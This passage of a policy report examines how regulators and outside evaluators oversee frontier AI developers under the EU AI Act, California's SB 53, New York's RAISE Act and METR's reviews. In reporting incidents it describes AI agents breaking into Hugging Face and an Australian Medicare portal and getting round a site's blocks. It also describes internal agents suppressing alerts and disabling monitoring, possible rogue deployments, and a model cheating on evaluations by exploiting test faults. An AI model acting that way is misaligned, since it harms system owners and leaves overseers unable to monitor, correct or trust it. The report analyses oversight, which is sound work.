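The Commission said it held the workshops because developers were the code's main addressees. This reasoning had some merit, since the chairs needed to know whether a company could carry out a proposed test, and often only the company could tell them. The Commission also promised to share the minutes with all participants, but an advocacy group that reads them afterwards can't challenge a developer's claim while the chairs are still deciding.

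Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal would have handled this better by letting a few representatives of the public attend the workshops, with confidentiality rules for any trade secrets. The broad consultation was no substitute for attending these smaller meetings, because nearly 1,000 participants were too many for real negotiation.

It is hard to say how much the companies gained, because nobody knows what code the chairs would have written without the workshops, and a change that a company requested may also have improved the code. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the developers did not get everything they wanted. The provision for outside testing also survived, although it burdens them. Its exceptions are the kind a developer would request, but a sensible official might have added them too.

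### The scientific panel

The Act also established a scientific panel to advise the Commission from outside the industry. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 in a personal capacity. Under Article 68, the Commission selects members for their scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest.

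The independence rule is stricter than British hiring practice, so the panel may lack some inside knowledge of the companies. A declaration of interests also won't show whether an academic hopes to get a job or a research grant from a developer later.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90, which it can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. After informing the board of member state representatives, the Commission can then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model.

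The Commission does not have to act on an alert. It can also investigate without one, so an alert matters mainly when officials have missed a danger or are reluctant to pursue it. A written warning from 60 experts would then be hard to ignore, especially if it became public. The panel has no direct access to developers. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but otherwise relies on what officials pass on or what others have published.

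The panel's known contribution to enforcement has so far been smaller. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October 2026, the panel suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is useful because a regulator that depends on information requests needs someone who knows what to ask.

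### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

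The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, these requests concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data, so their number overstates the safety effort. A separate set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received this second set. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen later told the German news agency dpa that the companies the Commission had contacted included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

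The companies may not have been required to answer the requests, although Rhein-Zeitung and Mondaq both describe them as binding. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that under the AI Act's rules for certain AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, Mondaq treats ignoring a request as grounds for a fine. The distinction has not mattered much yet, because Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had replied.

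The requests followed the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A regulator without legal powers could not have compelled the companies to provide more.

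On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

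Any power to demand information is seriously limited because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Fines can only discourage it from hiding the incidents it knows about. The AI Office would have to check whether the developer's monitoring could detect such incidents, and for that it needs access to logs and people who can interpret them.

Euronews described the Commission as investigating both companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, telling ECO that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. On her account, the AI Office was still at the stage of requesting information more than two months after it began using its powers.

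### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption places testing outside the Commission's authority. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. If a model escapes during an internal test before its release, the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

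The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the rules ignored everything before release. Arab48 reports Virkkunen's view that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission also holds that a model remains the same model throughout the stages of its development. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase does not easily describe a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment.

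The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, but the exemption is explicit, so a court could side with the companies. Their position would be much weaker for any model they had already released in Europe when the incident happened.

The AI Office's authority over internal deployment is similarly unclear. Another recital suggests that a model does not count as on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use a powerful model to speed up its own research for months before the AI Office had clear authority over it. The EU could remove the doubt by extending risk assessment and incident reporting duties to internal use of any model above the systemic-risk threshold.

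### Staff to use the powers

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. UK AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

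The comparison isn't exact, since the AI Office can draw on other parts of the Commission and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model. But the safety unit has a broader job than UK AISI. It has to read the reports developers send before each release, follow up on incidents, judge whether outside evaluators are independent, and prepare decisions that will survive a court challenge.

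The think tank Pour Demain concluded that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that it recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If most of that work now falls to the safety unit, the number of supervisors would have to roughly quadruple to reach that figure. Frontier models may change a great deal before 2030, so hiring most of these people sooner would be worth the expense.

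The Commission is also looking for help elsewhere. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, with model testing among his subjects. It invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety and set aside one part of the contract for evaluating AI agents. Article 92 would also let it appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model. Contractors can fill gaps quickly, but some may also want work from developers, so the AI Office should apply its own independence criteria to them.

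In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments to test advanced models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but would not give details. Until those environments are ready, the AI Office will find it hard to use its right of access to a model, except through outside experts or on the developer's own systems.

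A small staff can send a request for information to thirty companies in a day, but reading the replies takes far longer, and finding what a company left out may require running the model. If the AI Office can't do that work, developers may learn that a long and technically correct answer is usually enough, much as Wagner describes companies overwhelming American agencies with paper. The Commission could reduce this risk by asking for less and checking more of it. For example, it could require the raw results of a few important tests and have its own experts repeat those tests.

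The AI Office's legal powers are worth having even before it adds technical staff. It needs only money and recruitment to add them, whereas giving UK AISI comparable powers would take a new law.

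## Disclosure and incident reporting under American state laws

California and New York have also passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety information. Neither law lets officials demand access to a model, as the European Commission can, so both depend heavily on what companies disclose. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought most of the act into line with California's law, and the two laws now share many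 definitions almost word for word.

Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and controls catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

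The developer writes its own framework and then has to follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can face a fine, which gives it a reason to promise little. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York may have slightly more leverage over vague frameworks, because its law requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one.

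When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, and an ordinary system card can serve as one. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither law requires outside evaluation, though Illinois requires audits. A large developer that used no outside evaluators must still say so.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the originals for five years, but neither law requires them to send the originals to the state. By contrast, signatories of the European code normally send unredacted reports to the EU's AI Office.

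Both laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Officials may struggle to enforce this prohibition without access to the models.

### What the state receives

The table compares the final versions of the laws, as enacted in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

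| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
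| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Registration | None | Every two years, for large developers |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

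Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders negotiated the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger. The trigger may matter as much as the deadline, because under California's rule a company could investigate for weeks before accepting that it has discovered an incident.

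Both laws count four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

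Only the last kind covers near misses. If thieves took the weights of a frontier model and hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, neither law would clearly require a report, although the European code would. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. The paper adds that audits before release may not prevent them all. If that is right, officials should most want reports of near misses, because they can still act on those.

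The public sees very little of what companies report. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the act's reporting section, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law, and California does the same. Each state will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined incident information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are few large developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a company anonymous.

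California and New York can each let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one exists, instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California officials could stop hearing about incidents directly.

On New York's registration form, a developer lists its main owners and the people officials should contact. Large developers also pay for the office that oversees them, in shares set by the Department of Financial Services. This is safer than the arrangement Gujarat's plants used, because a developer can't reduce its share by finding a friendlier overseer. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer, but the act also bars an unregistered developer from operating a frontier model in the state.

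### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them or use a contract to keep them quiet.

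Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can make reports anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except for any whom the employee accuses.

If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This provision is useful because an employer can usually find another reason to fire someone, and the employee rarely has the documents to disprove it.

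California's new whistleblower section doesn't cover engineers outside the safety team, who would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't mention disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on general employment law. Boeing's experience with MCAS suggests such gaps are a real weakness, because employees who know about a danger may not report it.

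### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to outsiders for use. It does not have to publish anything about a model that only its own staff use, or that it shares with outsiders mainly for testing. This can leave out models involved in security incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

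For internal models, the two laws rely on confidential summaries. A large developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the laws don't specify what an assessment has to cover or how detailed the summary should be. The developer's framework must address internal use, but the developer could still meet the summary requirement with a few reassuring paragraphs every three months.

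To know whether a law applies to a secret model, officials need facts such as how much computing power the developer used to train it. In New York, they must also know whether the company develops or runs the model at least partly in the state. But developers have to report only if the law already applies to them, and neither law requires them to report how much computing power they used.

The revenue threshold makes this worse. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model above the compute threshold and uses it only for its own research. With no sales, it would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to give the state a framework or any summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but neither law sets a fine for a smaller developer that fails to do so, and officials might not learn that the model exists.

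The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem by requiring the state's Department of Technology, starting in 2027, to review the law's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A better solution would be to make every company register when it starts training a model above the threshold, regardless of its revenue or release plans. It would have to disclose little more than its name, the amount of computing power and a contact person.

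Officials also need better summaries. The questions that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues list in their paper on internal deployments, such as how long a model runs without human steering, would make a good template. New York's office could probably require answers without a new law, because it can add reporting requirements by regulation. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power.

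*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024), published before either state acted, considers how developers should share such information with government, other developers and independent experts. The two laws deal mainly with reporting to government. Officials may pass incident reports to certain other public bodies, but the laws don't provide for sending them to competitors or scientists. That is sensible for a full account of a company's internal models, which could expose its research strategy. But if an agent escapes from a test environment through a flaw in common software, other developers need to know about the flaw quickly, though they don't need the company's name. Independent experts need more detail, including logs, to judge whether the company has correctly explained what went wrong.

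### The Medicare notification

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

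| Date in Australia | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
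| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The documents and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* support the June date.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese said that the agent "found a way around those blocks" when the site refused it, and he wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

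OpenAI took 83 days to notify the Australian government of the breach. It had apparently not noticed the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling the government. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that the week before, OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The company could evidently notify people much faster once it decided not to wait for all the facts.

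Neither American law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but the result would probably have been the same if it had been. Nobody was hurt, and any damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got round an Australian website's controls, but the fourth kind of incident requires deceiving the developer's own monitoring, which the published accounts don't describe.

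If the breach had been reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August in California and 15 August at the latest in New York. OpenAI would have struggled to justify missing New York's deadline by saying it needed more facts, since a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A law would have to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to detect a break-in to do that.

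The report would also have gone to the wrong government. California may forward incident reports to the federal government and to state bodies, but SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's government. Neither law requires a developer whose model enters a system without permission to tell the system's owner. Legislators should add this duty, with the same deadline and trigger as New York's, because the owner can fix the vulnerability and look for further damage. The notice should go to someone who will read it promptly.

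OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and Kwon said the company had tried to devise "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". It had already been criticised over another episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed this publicly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that such behaviour, with no measurable harm, does not fit cleanly into any of the European code's reporting categories. It would not fit easily under the state laws either. OpenAI introduced its own disclosure framework in September, but the company can change that framework itself.

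### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that the break-in happened. Bonta alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that it misled the public about safety.

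IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims by California against OpenAI. The first is brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to prove a breach of SB 53.

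The older laws offer Bonta some advantages over SB 53, which defines incidents narrowly and provides only for fines. In this suit, he can ask the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct. The fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $200,000 each. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company far more than the fines.

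Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, his complaint also cites the company's own publications, including its disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An attorney general's investigative power therefore offers one way around the circular problem with internal models,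 but officials first need a reason to investigate, and in this case the incident had become public months earlier.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) carries a similar reply. The same problem at other companies doesn't show that OpenAI handled it responsibly, but it is a fair objection to treating OpenAI's disclosures as proof that it is the worst offender. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

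Other states also allege that OpenAI failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released", whereas OpenAI describes the main model as internal-only. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it has not released.

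The suit could make companies more careful about both testing and what they write down. If OpenAI's own disclosures become the main evidence against it, a competitor may investigate its own agents less thoroughly. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by seeking much harsher penalties for concealed incidents than for those a company reports promptly. That would work only if companies that concealed incidents had a real chance of being caught.

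The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also looking into AI developers. An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The inquiry is not a finding that any of them broke the law. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, so it could compare several developers' public statements with their internal records, including those of developers that have disclosed far less than OpenAI.

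## METR's reviews of AI companies by agreement

METR can't compel a company to produce anything. The nonprofit has still seen unreleased models and internal records at several frontier developers, because it negotiated for access. It began in 2022 as the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The team announced in 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

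In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early evaluations of these models, which it carried out under non-disclosure agreements, as informal pilots or research collaborations.

Companies that share confidential information with outside reviewers want assurance that it will be protected. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few staff may see. The policy also covers information about METR's funding and its relations with AI companies, so some of the facts a reader would need to judge METR may be confidential.

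### The Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also answered a questionnaire about the models' abilities, use and monitoring, and about how fast AI was progressing.

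METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. The report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

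METR reviewed companies because much of the danger it studies comes from internal deployment. A test before release comes too late if staff have already used the model for months. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and security, so the same model could be safe at one developer and dangerous at another. METR plans to repeat the reviews periodically, whether or not a release is near, which should also give it more time than an evaluator who receives a model a few days before launch.

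METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months as the models improved.

METR used information from the companies and also tested the models itself. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR's *Updates* reports that this exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Such exercises provide the best kind of evidence about safeguards, but METR had this evidence for only one of the four companies.

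The biggest weakness of the agreements was that a company could leave without anyone outside finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company with a terrible private report therefore had the strongest reason to leave, and would have faced few consequences for doing so. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, so they have no grounds for thinking worse of a developer that is missing from the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, which is a good sign, but METR wrote its report knowing that they could leave.

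METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious, and companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

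Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because readers learn that the industry has a problem but not which company has the weakest safeguards. That puts little pressure on any single company to improve. But a ranking might have driven away the companies at the bottom, and METR could not make them stay. For a first attempt, getting four competitors to take part was probably more valuable than ranking them.

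METR ran another exercise between August and October, and its terms for redactions have become clearer. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

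In June 2026, a month after the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under more restrictive terms. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it.

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

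The evaluation did depend partly on what OpenAI provided. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests, and the result changed enormously with how METR counted the cheating:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
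| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It instead used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion seems reasonable, but without a robust measurement of its own, METR was in a weak position to contradict OpenAI's figures.

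METR gives no sign that OpenAI abused its right of approval, but such a right would be a problem even if companies used it only occasionally. If evaluators carried out 100 evaluations on these terms, 20 reached alarming conclusions, and companies blocked half of those 20, readers would see 80 reassuring reports and 10 alarming ones. Even if every published report were accurate, readers would think that about 11% of evaluations find something alarming, when the true figure is 20%.

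A public list of every evaluation METR starts would help, as would a list of UK AISI's requests, but companies might not want to give up the option of withdrawing secretly. METR can also test models after their release without involving the developer, as it did in 2025 with Alibaba's Qwen and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The developer's lawyers don't need to approve those reports, but METR learns nothing about what happens inside the company.

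That limitation matters more as models improve. OpenAI had told METR about incidents of GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving during internal use. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices minor misbehaviour would probably notice worse. But if a later model appeared to behave better, it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators could not determine this through an ordinary pre-release evaluation and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

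### Six days at OpenAI

METR got a closer look at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to answer their questions and provide more data.

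On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. The team noted that this left gaps, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the last visit, including some of the earlier ones. Altogether the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

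To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team took a random sample of 100 messages and searched for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This check could have exposed a set of transcripts that OpenAI had left out, but not anything missing from both the transcripts and the messages, since OpenAI supplied both. The team could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run new tests on the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

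OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on a list of seven questions. These did not include how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its planned fixes would work. The public therefore couldn't learn from the inquiry whether something similar was likely to happen again.

METR had published a much broader standard for investigations the day before the team arrived. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess the developer's countermeasures. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The team's six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of the narrower kind.

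Even so, three people could not read all the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The team had AI agents do much of the reading, then checked as much as it could of the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

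These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. The team found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. The team noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. Repeating some of the work with a different company's model would have been a good check, but OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

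Mother Jones, an American magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, used these limits to argue that the study was far from complete. It quoted Greenblatt's description of the AI agents' output as often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The criticism is fair, but METR had disclosed most of these problems itself, and without AI the team could not have covered so much material in six days. The study's basic sequence of events, which the team could compare across two sets of records, is better supported than its account of how the agents typically reasoned.

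METR took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The team also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, which METR says it did not do for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

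The authors stood by their conclusions, but they knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and they admitted that this had influenced some of their decisions. Official air crash investigators have less reason to worry about this because they don't need an invitation from the airline. OpenAI deserves some credit for bringing outsiders in early and giving them more data when they asked, but a company with more to hide could have kept them out.

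### METR's money and personal ties

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and does not allow employees of frontier developers to donate. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

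The free model access that companies give METR can be worth a lot of money. The same month, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had broken into a badly secured application and stolen a key to publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR. METR believes that the attacker saw no sensitive information, but the theft may make it harder to persuade companies to trust METR with their secrets.

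Critics publicly questioned METR's independence in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a suitable evaluator to work inside AI companies. The critics, including David Sacks, pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

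This reply deals with direct payments, but the critics also meant indirect ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR but admits that this is impossible to prove.

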